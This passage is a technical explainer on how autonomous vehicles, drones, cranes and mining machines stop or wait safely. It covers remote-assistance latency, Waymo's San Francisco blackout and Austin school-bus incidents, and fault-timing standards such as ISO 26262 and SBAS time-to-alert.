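On the same day as the freeway recall, Waymo filed a second recall, covering junctions where police direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software on November 6.

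Here the car needed to store the last instruction, just as a tracker keeps a record of a pedestrian who disappears behind a van. If an officer tells a car to stop and then disappears behind a bus, the instruction still applies. Waiting does little harm because the car is already stationary and the officer will probably reappear within seconds. But if the officer waves the car through and disappears when it is halfway across, the car has to finish crossing or find somewhere clear to stop.

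Slowing down is also not always enough. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo cars that could detect a flooded lane on a higher-speed road, slow down, and still drive into it. If the doubt remains, the car has to stop before it reaches the water.

### Hovering and circling

A multirotor drone can stop almost anywhere in the air. Braking at 5 m/s² from 15 m/s, it comes to a hover in 3 seconds and needs about 23 metres of clear air ahead.

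But hovering uses battery power, and the drone needs to know its position to stay in one place. Neither is a problem if the late answer is a route or the name of an object on the ground. If the position estimate itself is missing, the drone can stay level but will drift with the wind, which in a 5 m/s wind could be as much as 50 metres in 10 seconds.

A fixed-wing drone needs air flowing over its wings to stay up, so it can't hover. Its equivalent is to fly in a circle. The radius of the circle is:

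r = v² ÷ (g × tan φ)

Here *v* is the drone's speed, *g* is 9.8 m/s² and φ (phi) is the angle at which it banks. At 20 m/s and 30 degrees, the radius is about 71 metres and each lap takes 22 seconds. The drone therefore needs a clear circle more than 140 metres across, with extra room for wind. Such a circle is easy to find over open farmland but may not exist in a valley or between tall buildings, so the drone must check for one before it flies in.

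### When a drone loses its radio link

A lost-link procedure is what a drone does when it no longer receives messages from its operator. Most drones start a timer when the messages stop. If the link doesn't return before the timer runs out, the software carries out an action the operator chose before the flight. The drone may hover for a while, land where it is, or continue its mission. Often it climbs to a height that clears obstacles, flies back to its starting point and lands. As a last resort, it can cut its motors.

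The timer is another confirmation delay. If it is very short, every brief loss of signal interrupts the flight. If it lasts 5 seconds, a drone at 15 m/s flies 75 metres without its operator. This does little harm if the drone can avoid obstacles on its own, but a drone that a person is steering by video could crash.

Hovering while it waits for the link to return also uses up the battery a drone needs to get home. Suppose a drone is 3 kilometres away with 12 minutes of battery, flies at 15 m/s and needs 2 minutes for landing and reserve. In still air, the flight back takes 200 seconds, so the drone can wait for 400. Against a headwind of 10 m/s, its ground speed falls to 5 m/s and the flight takes 600 seconds, so it can't wait at all. A fixed wait of, say, two minutes would be shorter than necessary in still air and would use up the battery kept for landing and reserve in the headwind.

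If one radio failure affects several drones, they may all fly back to the same place at the same height. Operators can avoid this by giving each drone its own return height and landing spot.

A drone that keeps flying out of control can be more dangerous than one that falls. In July 2019, a pilot lost control of a 95-kilogram demonstration drone, the Alauda Airspeeder, at Goodwood aerodrome in southern England. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch found that the emergency switch meant to stop the drone had no effect when the pilot used it. The drone climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. When its battery ran out, it fell into a field about 40 metres from occupied houses, without hurting anyone.

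For that drone, the safe state was on the ground inside an area kept clear of people, so it could stop safely only while it was above that area. Each second that the switch failed made a fall more dangerous. A stop command sent by radio can also fail for the same reason as the controls. It is safer to let the drone fly only while it receives a signal, and to end the flight when the signal stops. But every long dropout then causes a crash or a forced landing, so this design suits a demonstration over an empty field better than a delivery over a town.

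### Rules for flights beyond the operator's sight

Lost-link procedures matter most when the operator can't see the drone, since someone watching it can at least warn people below. In the United States, the Part 107 rules generally require operators to keep small commercial drones in sight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows limited flights out of sight through waivers and exemptions, according to AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026). CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* reports that after Hurricane Helene, the line-of-sight requirement hampered many of the most valuable flights, such as those over long stretches of flooded highway.

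The FAA wants to make such flights routine. Its August 2025 proposal, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, would set performance-based rules, known as Part 108, for drones at low altitude. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final version was still under government review on December 3, 2026, four days before its legal deadline.

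One disputed part of the proposal affects whether a drone can safely wait in the air. It would require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to drones in some circumstances. Pilots can only give way to drones they see, and a small hovering drone is hard to see from a moving cockpit. The FAA reopened public comments on this point in January 2026. Ryan reports that a later review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found gaps in the FAA's plans for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

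### How heavy machines stop

Engineers distinguish two kinds of stop for industrial machines. A safety device triggers a protective stop, for example when a scanner detects a person inside the separation distance. The machine may be able to resume once the person has left. A person triggers an emergency stop, usually by pressing a red button. The machine must then stay stopped until someone resets the button, and the reset alone must not start it again.

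IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories according to what happens to the power:

- **Category 0:** The machine cuts power to its motors and other actuators at once. It stops through friction or mechanical brakes, and the software has no further say in how.
- **Category 1:** The machine keeps power while it brakes under control, then cuts it.
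- **Category 2:** The machine brakes under control and keeps the power on while it stands still.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Category 2 is convenient for short waits because the machine can resume immediately, but it needs working software and sensors to ensure the machine stays still. If the machine is stopping because its computer has become unreliable, a category 0 stop depends least on that computer.

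Cutting the power immediately isn't always the safest choice, though. A large haul truck may need power to steer, and trucks with electric drive use their wheel motors to slow down. If the truck is moving downhill round a bend, it is probably safer to brake under control first and cut the power once it has stopped.

The slope also lengthens the stop. A truck that brakes at 2 m/s² from 40 km/h on level ground stops in 5.6 seconds and 31 metres. On a 10% downhill slope, gravity cancels almost half of that braking, so the truck needs about 11 seconds and 60 metres. Once stopped on the slope, it depends on its parking brake and the ground beneath it, which matter little on level ground. If a decision is late and the truck can still stop before the ramp, it should wait there.

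### A load that keeps moving

A crane can stop within a second, but its load keeps moving. Suppose a crane moves a load sideways at 1 m/s on 10 metres of rope. If the top of the rope stops instantly, the load swings about 1 metre past it, then about 1 metre to the other side, and a full swing takes 6.3 seconds. If the crane instead slows down evenly over 6.3 seconds, the load ends up almost still, but it travels another 3.2 metres as the crane slows.

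The right stop therefore depends on how close people are. The crane has to stop hard if someone is standing 2 metres beyond the load, even though the load will swing, but the gentler stop is better when there are 10 metres of clear space. An automatic crane can choose between them only if it has data on where people are, and that data may be what is late.

A crane load hanging still is only temporarily safe. Spring-loaded brakes can hold it without power, but a gust may set it swinging or someone may walk underneath. The load is lastingly safe once it is on the ground, but the crane can't lower it blindly because the ground may not be clear. Engineers can choose a landing spot before the lift and keep it fenced off, so that the crane can put the load down there without a new decision. The same applies to an excavator carrying a pipe on its bucket. An excavator that is only digging can usually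 rest its bucket on the ground it has just been working on, provided that nobody has climbed into the trench.

### Autonomous machines in mines

ISO 17757 is the international safety standard for autonomous and semi-autonomous machines in earth-moving and mining. The first edition, *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017), covers the machines and the systems and infrastructure around them, such as communication networks and site supervision software. Another standard covers plain remote control. ISO reviewed and confirmed the current edition, *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), in 2024.

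The 2017 edition sets requirements for two kinds of stop from outside the machine. An all-stop system halts the site's autonomous machines together, and a remote stop system lets someone halt a machine from a distance. The standard's list of perception failures groups late detection with failure to detect, and puts detection of objects that don't exist in a separate category, which matches the division between missed detections and false activations.

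The standard also covers who may enter the zone where the machines operate. These controls make stopping much safer than on a public road. If a truck stops on a haul road, the only drivers who encounter it are trained and know that autonomous trucks sometimes stop without warning, and the site can send someone to move it.

Stopping everything can still cause trouble. If a network failure halts every truck in an open pit with a single ramp, one may stop on the ramp and block an ambulance's way out. A site can reduce this risk by letting trucks finish the stretch they are on and halt at a wider spot, if they can do so without the network.

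A stop helps only if it begins in time. In August 2014, an autonomous haul truck at a mine in Western Australia turned across the path of an oncoming manned water truck, and the two collided. The state's mines regulator reported that the autonomous truck had detected the water truck but could not stop soon enough to avoid it. Both vehicles could have stopped safely almost anywhere on that road if either the software or the driver had received a few seconds' more warning of the other vehicle's path.

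## Waiting for a remote human's answer

A stopped car has time to request help from a person. Companies that run driverless cars employ remote staff who look at the car's camera images and reply. A person takes much longer to respond than any program in the car, and can also be wrong.

### Advice and remote driving

In remote assistance, a distant person advises a vehicle that keeps driving itself. This person, usually called an agent, might confirm that a road is closed or suggest a way round a parked lorry. In remote driving, the person steers, accelerates and brakes over a wireless link.

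A remote driver is part of the car's control loop, so a delay of a few hundred milliseconds matters a lot. Suppose the video takes 150 ms to reach the driver and each command takes 150 ms to get back. At 30 mph, the car travels about 4 metres in that time, on top of the distance it covers while the driver reacts. The driver also sees the effect of every steering correction late, which can make the car swing more and more widely, as in other delayed control loops.

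A remote agent who only gives advice doesn't control the car in real time. If a child runs into the road while the agent is reading the car's question, the car has to brake using its own sensors, however fast the network is.

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven developers of self-driving vehicles how they use remote staff. His office's resulting report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, cites research suggesting that 300 ms of latency can make remote driving dangerous. It adds that no research or federal standard has established a similar limit for remote assistance.

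Most of the seven companies rule out remote driving. Aurora's driverless trucks don't allow it at all (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information*). Tesla allows it as a last resort, for example to move a car stuck in a bad spot. Tesla says in its letter to the senator that staff can take over only at 2 mph or less and can then drive at no more than 10 mph. At 10 mph, a car travels 1.3 metres in 300 ms instead of 4.

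Waymo has a tool for cars that stop in the freeway lane next to the shoulder. A remote agent can prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

### Where the seconds go

When a car requests advice, it sends its question and images, waits for a free agent, and then waits for that agent to understand the scene and enter an answer, which travels back to the car. Network latency covers only the time the request and answer spend in transit.

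Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way latency of about 150 ms for its US centres and 250 ms for those abroad, which are in the Philippines. The whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, according to Waymo's letter. Assuming the agent needs 8 seconds, the car waits 8.3 seconds for an answer from the US and 8.5 for one from the Philippines, so moving all the work to the US would shorten the wait by only about 2%.

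The agent's thinking time also makes the answer stale. If the agent decides from video shown 3 seconds before the car moves, a pedestrian may have crossed a whole lane in the meantime. A faster network hardly shortens this delay, so the car has to check that the advice still fits the scene before acting on it.

### What the companies told the senator

The senator's report gives these one-way delays:

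| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | Not reported |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms | Not reported |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not reported |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | Not reported |
| Zoox | Not reported | 333 ms |
| Aurora | None given | None given |
| Tesla | None given | None given |

The senator's staff describe a wide range of delays, from 100 ms to at least 300 ms, but the 300 ms covers only one direction of Motional's link. Motional's round trip takes 380 ms, slightly less than Nuro's if Nuro's 200 ms applies in each direction. On the same assumption, Waymo's overseas link has the longest round trip in the table, at 500 ms.

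These figures leave out the most important delay, the wait for a free agent. Markey had asked for the average and worst-case time from a car's request until a person starts dealing with it, but the companies that gave numbers mostly gave network delays. Waymo's figures are medians, so half of its messages take longer. All seven companies also refused to say how often their vehicles need help, so outsiders can't calculate how busy the agents are.

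### The senator's concern and the companies' reply

Markey's main worry about latency is that an agent looking at an old picture may give wrong or outdated advice when a car is in danger. His staff note that Waymo's delay is two-thirds longer when the agent is abroad, and they think the longest delays at May Mobility and Zoox may be too long for a dangerous situation. Waymo replied that distance matters much less than network quality. Its US centres are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency.

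More broadly, the companies reply that the vehicle never depends on the agent for safety. It keeps driving itself while it waits, and it can reject advice. Zoox's letter says that even if an agent has stale information, the car "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality". Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter that path. If Aurora's staff don't respond, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

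This argument is convincing for collisions, because the car can check whether a path is clear with its own sensors, but less so for questions about what a scene means. A car requests help deciding whether a bus is showing its stop signals because its own software is uncertain, so it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

The reply also depends on the car being able to wait safely. Several companies told Senator Markey that their cars go to a minimal risk condition, usually at the side of the road, if they can't reach an agent in time. As his staff note, this works only if the car can get there without the agent's help.

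### San Francisco, December 20, 2025

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco in December 2025, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote human agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was much smaller.

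Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals on the day of the power outage, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But the outage also caused a surge of confirmation requests to remote agents, who fell behind. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the traffic jams.

Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that videos showed cars stuck at junctions with their hazard lights on. The Voice of San Francisco reports almost 1,600 stoppages. That is about one for every four or five signals crossed, although some stoppages may have happened elsewhere.

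The surge also delayed city dispatchers, who made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports. That is more than 100 times the 30 seconds California's new rules allow. San Francisco later told the state regulator about three events in which Waymo's cars directly affected the fire department's response.

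Waymo eventually paused its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It resumed service the next day.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. A car's decision to ask was reasonable at any single junction, but the number of cars asking at once caused the trouble.

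In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that a car that simply pauses in a live lane while it waits, in a way a human driver would not, may not deserve to be classed as level 4. Level 4 cars are supposed to reach a safe stop without human help. Smith wants the SAE standard to set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition, which can now be almost any stop.

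### Why waits grow so suddenly

Waits rise steeply as the number of requests approaches what the staff can answer. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, for about 3,000 cars. Suppose each request occupies an agent for 30 seconds, which is probably longer than a simple question takes on a normal day. The 70 agents can then answer 140 requests a minute.

If requests arrive at random and any agent can take any request, a standard formula from telephone engineering, known as Erlang C, gives the average wait for a free agent:

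average wait = P × s ÷ (N − b)

The average wait is *P* × *s* ÷ (*N* − *b*), where *P* is the probability that all agents are busy, *s* is the handling time, *N* is the number of agents and *b* is the average number who are busy. With 70 agents, a handling time of 30 seconds and 126 requests a minute, an average of 63 agents are busy and *P* is 29%, so the average wait is 0.29 × 30 ÷ 7, or 1.2 seconds.

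| Requests per minute | Share of capacity | Chance of having to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 80% | 5% | 0.1 s |
| 126 | 90% | 29% | 1.2 s |
| 133 | 95% | 57% | 4.9 s |
| 138 | 99% | 86% | 26 s |
| 160 | 114% | Nearly 100% | Keeps growing |

When demand rises from 126 to 138 requests a minute, an increase of less than 10%, the average wait becomes about 20 times as long. At the higher rate, the agents have almost no idle time left to catch up after a busy moment.

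When more than 140 requests arrive each minute, the agents can't keep up. At 160 requests a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes over four minutes to reach an agent. If demand then falls back to 112 a minute, the agents need another 21 minutes to clear the backlog.

If each request took 10 seconds to handle, the same staff could answer 420 a minute. At any given share of capacity in use, waits would be a third as long, but they would grow by the same factor as that share rose.

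### What the queue leaves unexplained

The model doesn't fully explain what happened in San Francisco. Even if the cars had crossed all 7,000 dark signals within five hours and sent a request at every one, they would have made only about 23 requests a minute. Seventy agents who needed 30 seconds for each could have handled 140 a minute, so at least one of the assumptions must have been wrong that day.

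Requests may have taken much longer than usual, for example because the junction was jammed and the car couldn't move even after an agent looked. If each request took three minutes, 70 agents could answer only 23 a minute, about the same as the demand in this rough estimate.

Fewer agents may also have been available for this kind of request. Waymo trains and certifies its agents for specific tasks, so some can be idle while others are overloaded. Small groups also cope worse with random peaks in demand. If each request takes 30 seconds to handle and agents are working at 90% of capacity, requests wait an average of 31 seconds with a group of seven agents, compared with 1.2 seconds with a group of 70.

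One power failure caused most of the requests, so they did not arrive at random. If 300 cars send a request at the same moment, the last ones wait two minutes for one of the 70 agents, even if hardly any other requests come in that hour.

Delays can also create more requests. Smith noticed some Waymo cars blocking others, and a blocked car may need help too. He suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays grow beyond what a staff shortage would cause. To clear such a jam, agents may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car separately.

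### What changed after the blackout

Waymo's main response was to reduce the number of requests. It began sending its cars information about power outages so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said the company can now tell cars not to contact an agent at dark traffic lights during a regionwide outage, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Waymo also promised to improve its emergency procedures.

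In the example, Waymo would need more than 80 agents just to keep up with 160 requests a minute. If the cars instead sent a fifth fewer requests, the original 70 agents could answer with an average wait of about 2 seconds.

Each remote confirmation that Waymo removes might have prevented a mistake. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests on their own before an agent answers, which suggests that many checks add little. It has not published how often an agent's answer corrects the car, so outsiders can't tell how much the checks at traffic lights without power improved safety.

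Limiting the number of cars on the road also reduces demand for remote agents. Zoox says it tracks how busy its agents are and, when needed, makes fewer cars available, brings in more agents or transfers requests to another centre. Making fewer cars available helps when demand rises gradually, but it helps less in a sudden blackout, because the cars are already on the road.

### Austin, January 12, 2026

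In the Austin case, the remote agent's answer was wrong, and how quickly the agent answered probably had little to do with the error. The facts come from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 on a clear morning, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. It was in the right-hand westbound lane of a road with two through lanes each way and no central divider. Its red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out, so the law required traffic in both directions to stop.

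An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went past in the lane next to the Waymo. The agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the stopped bus, and nobody was hurt.

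The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the passing cars prompted the robotaxi's question. The NTSB gives only the order of events, but this explanation is plausible because a bus's signals could look inactive when several drivers ignore them.

Markey's staff ask whether a slow connection gave the agent outdated information. A typical delay can't explain the mistake, because the agent was in the US, where Waymo's median latency is 150 ms, and the signals appear to have been on for much longer. A badly delayed or frozen image, poor image quality, or a simple error could explain it. The NTSB has not said what the agent saw or how long the answer took.

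### How much one answer should change

The car was right to stop, and it could have stayed where it was. The drivers behind it also had to wait for the bus, so waiting did almost no harm. Without the agent's answer, the car might have stayed stopped until the bus retracted its stop arms.

A single "No" was weak evidence for driving on. Suppose the car's software is 90% sure that the signals are active and agents answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time (both figures are invented). One "No" changes the odds that the signals are active from 9:1 to (9 × 0.02):(1 × 0.98), which is still a 16% chance and far too high when children may be crossing. A second "No" from another agent would reduce the chance to 0.4%, but only if the agents' mistakes are independent, which is unlikely if both look at the same unclear image.

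A wrong "Yes" would have kept the car waiting a little longer, while a wrong "No" could have killed a child. A car can therefore safely follow advice to stop at once, but it should have more evidence before following advice to move again after it has stopped.

Waymo told Markey in a letter dated February 17, 2026, that its cars can reject advice. This car had followed a wrong answer five weeks earlier. Waymo declined in the letter to describe any incidents in which remote assistance had played a part, saying this was confidential business information.

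### What has happened since

Waymo had installed its software fix for school buses by November 17, 2025, before the Austin error. According to NHTSA, that fix was for cars that started moving because their software wrongly determined that they were blocking the bus, so it would not stop a car from following a remote agent's wrong answer.

The NTSB published preliminary findings on March 3, 2026, but has not determined a probable cause. Its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*, updated in April, lists the case as ongoing. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it would appear in early 2027 at the soonest.

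Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that schools documented 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. NHTSA will investigate the causes of the incidents after the fix, so its inquiry may show whether other agents also gave wrong answers.

Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). This is encouraging, although police don't cite every violation, and schools close for the summer. Waymo has not announced a change to remote assistance in response to the Austin error. Its general policy is to withdraw an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and require more training. This may improve that agent's answers, but it doesn't change how much the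 car relies on a single answer.

### When an answer is worth the wait

Waiting for a remote human helps only if their answer is better than the car's own judgement and arrives while waiting is still safe. In San Francisco, the answers came too late for cars that were blocking a junction. In Austin, the car could wait safely, but the answer was worse than the decision the car had already made.

A simple rule covers both cases. A car should wait for an answer if:

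(e_car − e_answer) × H > c × w

Here *e_car* is the probability that the car's own decision is wrong, *e_answer* is the probability that its decision is wrong after the agent's advice, *H* is the harm of a wrong decision, *c* is the harm of each second spent waiting, and *w* is the wait in seconds.

Suppose a car at a dark junction makes the wrong decision once in 1,000 times on its own and once in 5,000 times with an agent's advice. If a wrong decision counts as 10,000 units of harm, the advice prevents an average of 8 units per decision. If each second of waiting in a busy junction counts as 0.1 units, the car should wait up to 80 seconds. An ordinary answer arrives well within that limit, but the four-minute wait in the overloaded queue exceeds it. In that case, the car should cross on its own judgement if its path is clear, or move out of the way if it can do so safely.

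*c* was almost zero for the car facing the school bus, so the car could have waited minutes. But if a wrong answer is likely enough to make *e_answer* higher than *e_car*, the left side is negative, and even an instant answer does harm.

Engineers would need real error rates to use the rule, and the companies' letters to Markey don't include any. The rule still shows why a car needs a time limit on its request, and why that limit should depend on where the car is stopped. A car can also send its request earlier. If it is travelling at 10 m/s and detects a dark traffic signal 100 metres ahead, it has at least 10 seconds before it reaches the junction, so an ordinary answer would often arrive before the car had to stop.

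## How a safety case weighs late outputs against wrong ones

Even a well-designed machine will produce some late outputs and some wrong ones, and its engineers still have to show that it is safe enough to use. Developers of self-driving vehicles often do this with a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

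Engineers often argue that a missing output is safer than a wrong one. The argument has three premises:

1. A clock can detect a late output, but a wrong output may look normal.
2. Once the machine detects a fault, it can switch to a fallback.
3. The fallback does less harm than acting on a wrong output.

If all three are true, a component should send nothing when its answer may be wrong. Suppose a car's planner normally sends a path every 100 ms. If no path arrives for 300 ms, the controller can detect the problem without any information about the road. But suppose the planner sends a smooth path, on time and in the right format, that swerves around an obstacle that isn't there. To reject it, another program would have to determine that the road is clear, which is the same problem the planner got wrong.

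### Fail-silent and fail-operational design

A fail-silent component gives either a correct output or none. SatSleuth's *Primary Civil Aviation Concerns with GPS* gives the example of ground-based radio navigation aids for aircraft, which monitor their own signals and typically shut down when they detect a significant error. A pilot notices a lost signal at once and can use another aid, but may not notice that a signal is slightly wrong.

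Engineers can make a computer fail-silent by running the same calculation on two processors and blocking the output if the results differ. This works well when a hardware fault corrupts one result, but poorly for the mistakes of neural networks, because two copies of a network that receive the same image will make the same mistake. Two different networks would catch more mistakes, but they would also disagree about many harmless details, so the check would block outputs the car could have used.

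A fail-operational system keeps working after a fault, at least until it reaches a safe state. A moving car's steering must work this way. Engineers often build such systems from fail-silent parts. If one of a car's two steering computers goes silent, the other takes over. If the faulty one instead keeps sending plausible commands, the car receives conflicting commands and has no simple way to choose between them. A third computer could break the tie, at extra cost.

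### Where the argument fails

A clock can detect a late output only if the output has a deadline. In September 1993, an Airbus A320 overran the runway in Warsaw, killing two people and seriously injuring 51. Thomas (2018) describes how the plane's software held back the brakes and reverse thrust until sensors showed that the plane had landed. The software checked for a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing gear leg and for wheels turning at 72 knots or more. But the plane touched down on one side first in a crosswind, and its wheels slid on the wet runway. The wheel brakes came on 4 seconds late and the reverse thrust 9 seconds late, by which time the plane had used more than half of the runway.

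No part had failed, and the software worked as its designers intended. They had a good reason to make it wait for confirmation of the landing, since reverse thrust in mid-air can cause a crash. But they had set no time limit for that confirmation, so no watchdog could have detected the delay. Airbus later lowered the load threshold to 2 tons.

Some wrong outputs are easy to detect. A path that turns more tightly than the car can steer, or an object that jumps 30 metres between two frames, fails a check that a computer can run almost instantly. The argument that a late output is safer than a wrong one is strongest for wrong outputs that pass such checks.

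The fallback also needs enough time to work. Suppose a car at 20 m/s detects an obstacle 40 metres ahead and waits for a plan with a 500 ms deadline. If the plan doesn't arrive, the system easily detects the missed deadline and the fallback brakes, but the brakes need another 200 ms to build up force. The car travels 14 metres before it starts to slow, and it hits the obstacle at about 22 km/h. A rough plan to brake, delivered after 100 ms, would have stopped the car in time.

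A fallback that starts in time may still be unsafe if, like a stop on a level crossing, it doesn't meet the four conditions for safe waiting.

Finally, the checker may block plans too often. Suppose a wrong swerve does 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary stop. Blocking doubtful plans is then worthwhile only if it causes fewer than 100 unnecessary stops for each wrong swerve it prevents. At ten plans a second, a checker that wrongly blocks one good plan in 10,000 would stop the car about every 17 minutes if each block caused a stop. The car can avoid most of these stops by briefly following its last approved plan and stopping only if several plans in a row are missing, but it then reacts later to real failures.

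### Four ways a command can be unsafe

Hazard analysis is the search for ways a system could cause harm. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), engineers look at each command a controller can give and ask when it would be unsafe. The *STPA Handbook* lists four types of unsafe control action and illustrates them with an aircraft's automatic brakes. The same types apply to a car:

| Type | Aircraft's automatic brakes | Automated car |
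|---|---|---|
| Controller doesn't give the command | Plane lands and doesn't brake | Car doesn't brake for a pedestrian |
| Controller gives the command | Plane brakes during takeoff | Car brakes hard on an empty road with a lorry behind it |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Plane brakes too long after touchdown | Car brakes after the last point at which it could stop |
| Stops too soon or lasts too long | Plane releases the brakes before it has slowed enough | Car releases the brakes when its detector loses the pedestrian |

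A wrong output can lead to any type of unsafe action in the table. A missed detection usually leads to the first type, and a false activation usually leads to the second. The second type also includes braking too weakly. A late output leads to the third type, or to the first if the command never comes.

STPA also requires engineers to define when a command counts as late. In the handbook's example, the plane brakes more than "TBD seconds" (to be determined) after touchdown. The designers of the Warsaw plane's software would have had to fill in that number.

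STPA is a worst-case method, so engineers list an unsafe action even if it is unlikely or a safeguard exists. For example, they list the failure of a plane's first braking system even if the plane has a second. A car's developers must likewise list late outputs even if the car has a fallback. The method helps engineers find both late and wrong outputs, but it doesn't show how many late outputs are worth accepting to prevent one wrong output.

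### How long a fault may last in a car

ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in car electronics, defines a time limit that applies to late and wrong outputs alike. The 2018 edition defines this limit, the fault-tolerant time interval (FTTI), as the shortest time between a fault in an electrical or electronic system and a hazardous event it could cause (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024, *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*). The definition assumes that no safety mechanism intervenes, according to engineering notes on the site nvdungx. Detecting the fault and reacting to it must together fit within the interval.

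A car that leaves a bend at 36 km/h while its steering computer keeps repeating an old command drifts 1 metre in the first second. If the edge of the lane is 1 metre away, the fault-tolerant time interval (FTTI) is one second. If a watchdog detects the missing commands after 300 ms and a backup computer takes control 200 ms later, the car has drifted 25 centimetres by then. It drifts about another 25 centimetres while the backup steers it back, so it stays in its lane.

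If the computer instead sends new commands that are wrong in the same way, the car drifts just as fast, but the watchdog doesn't react. Suppose another check detects the error only after 0.77 seconds, when the car is 60 centimetres off its path. The backup takes over at 0.97 seconds, just within the FTTI. But by then the car is moving sideways at almost 2 m/s, so it ends up about 1.9 metres off its path, well outside its lane. The two faults differ only in how long they take to detect.

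The example also shows that the FTTI depends on what counts as the hazardous event. The car crosses the line after one second, but the backup has to take over within about 0.7 seconds to prevent that. Jones and colleagues criticize the industry for judging subjectively when the hazardous event starts. They propose a hazard score from 0 to 100, based on factors such as distance, relative speed and visibility. Engineers would still have to choose a threshold for each situation. They would then trigger faults in tests or simulations and use the shortest time to reach the threshold as the FTTI, which would make the timing more consistent.

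Engineers also have to split the interval into time for detection and time for reaction. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) notes that ISO 26262 requires this division but gives very little guidance on how to do it.

### The six-second limit in aircraft navigation

Satellite navigation for aircraft has a time limit for wrong outputs. GPS can give a wrong position without warning, so networks of ground stations check its signals and send corrections and alerts to aircraft through other satellites. According to the textbook chapter *Satellite Based Augmentation Systems (SBAS)*, such a system must give an upper bound on the position error and warn the pilot within a fixed time if it can no longer guarantee that bound. This fixed time, called the time-to-alert, is six seconds for aircraft near the ground.

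At an approach speed of 70 m/s, a plane flies 420 metres in six seconds. That delay is acceptable because the pilot can stop descending and climb away, which is a well-practised fallback. A car at 20 m/s would travel 120 metres in that time, so it needs a much shorter limit on delay.

Checking takes up part of the six seconds. WAAS, the North American system, has one processor that calculates corrections and another that checks them before they go out. For EGNOS, the European system, *Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS*, by Renazé, Bourga and colleagues, describes a budget of 5.2 seconds for the system and 0.8 seconds for the display in the aircraft. The central computers have 750 ms to calculate and check the corrections. Waiting for the next measurement, waiting for the next broadcast slot and sending the message can each take a second.

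Some users want an alert within 1.5 to 5 seconds. Renazé and colleagues found that faster computers could cut the 750 ms to 250 ms without dropping the check. With other changes, such as more frequent measurements or faster data links, this would bring the total delay to about 4 seconds. A new type of alert message would bring it to about 2.5 seconds, but aircraft would need different receivers. Most of the delay comes from waiting and data transfer, as in many cars.

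The designers of these systems put reliable warnings above everything else, including uninterrupted service. They can do this partly because serious errors are rare. According to the chapter, there have been five major GPS clock or orbit faults since 2008, one of which caused errors of more than 400 metres. WAAS corrected the small faults that occurred in its view and warned users about the large ones. A car's neural networks make mistakes far more often, so a car that withheld its output after every suspected mistake would hardly be usable.

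### What the standards cover

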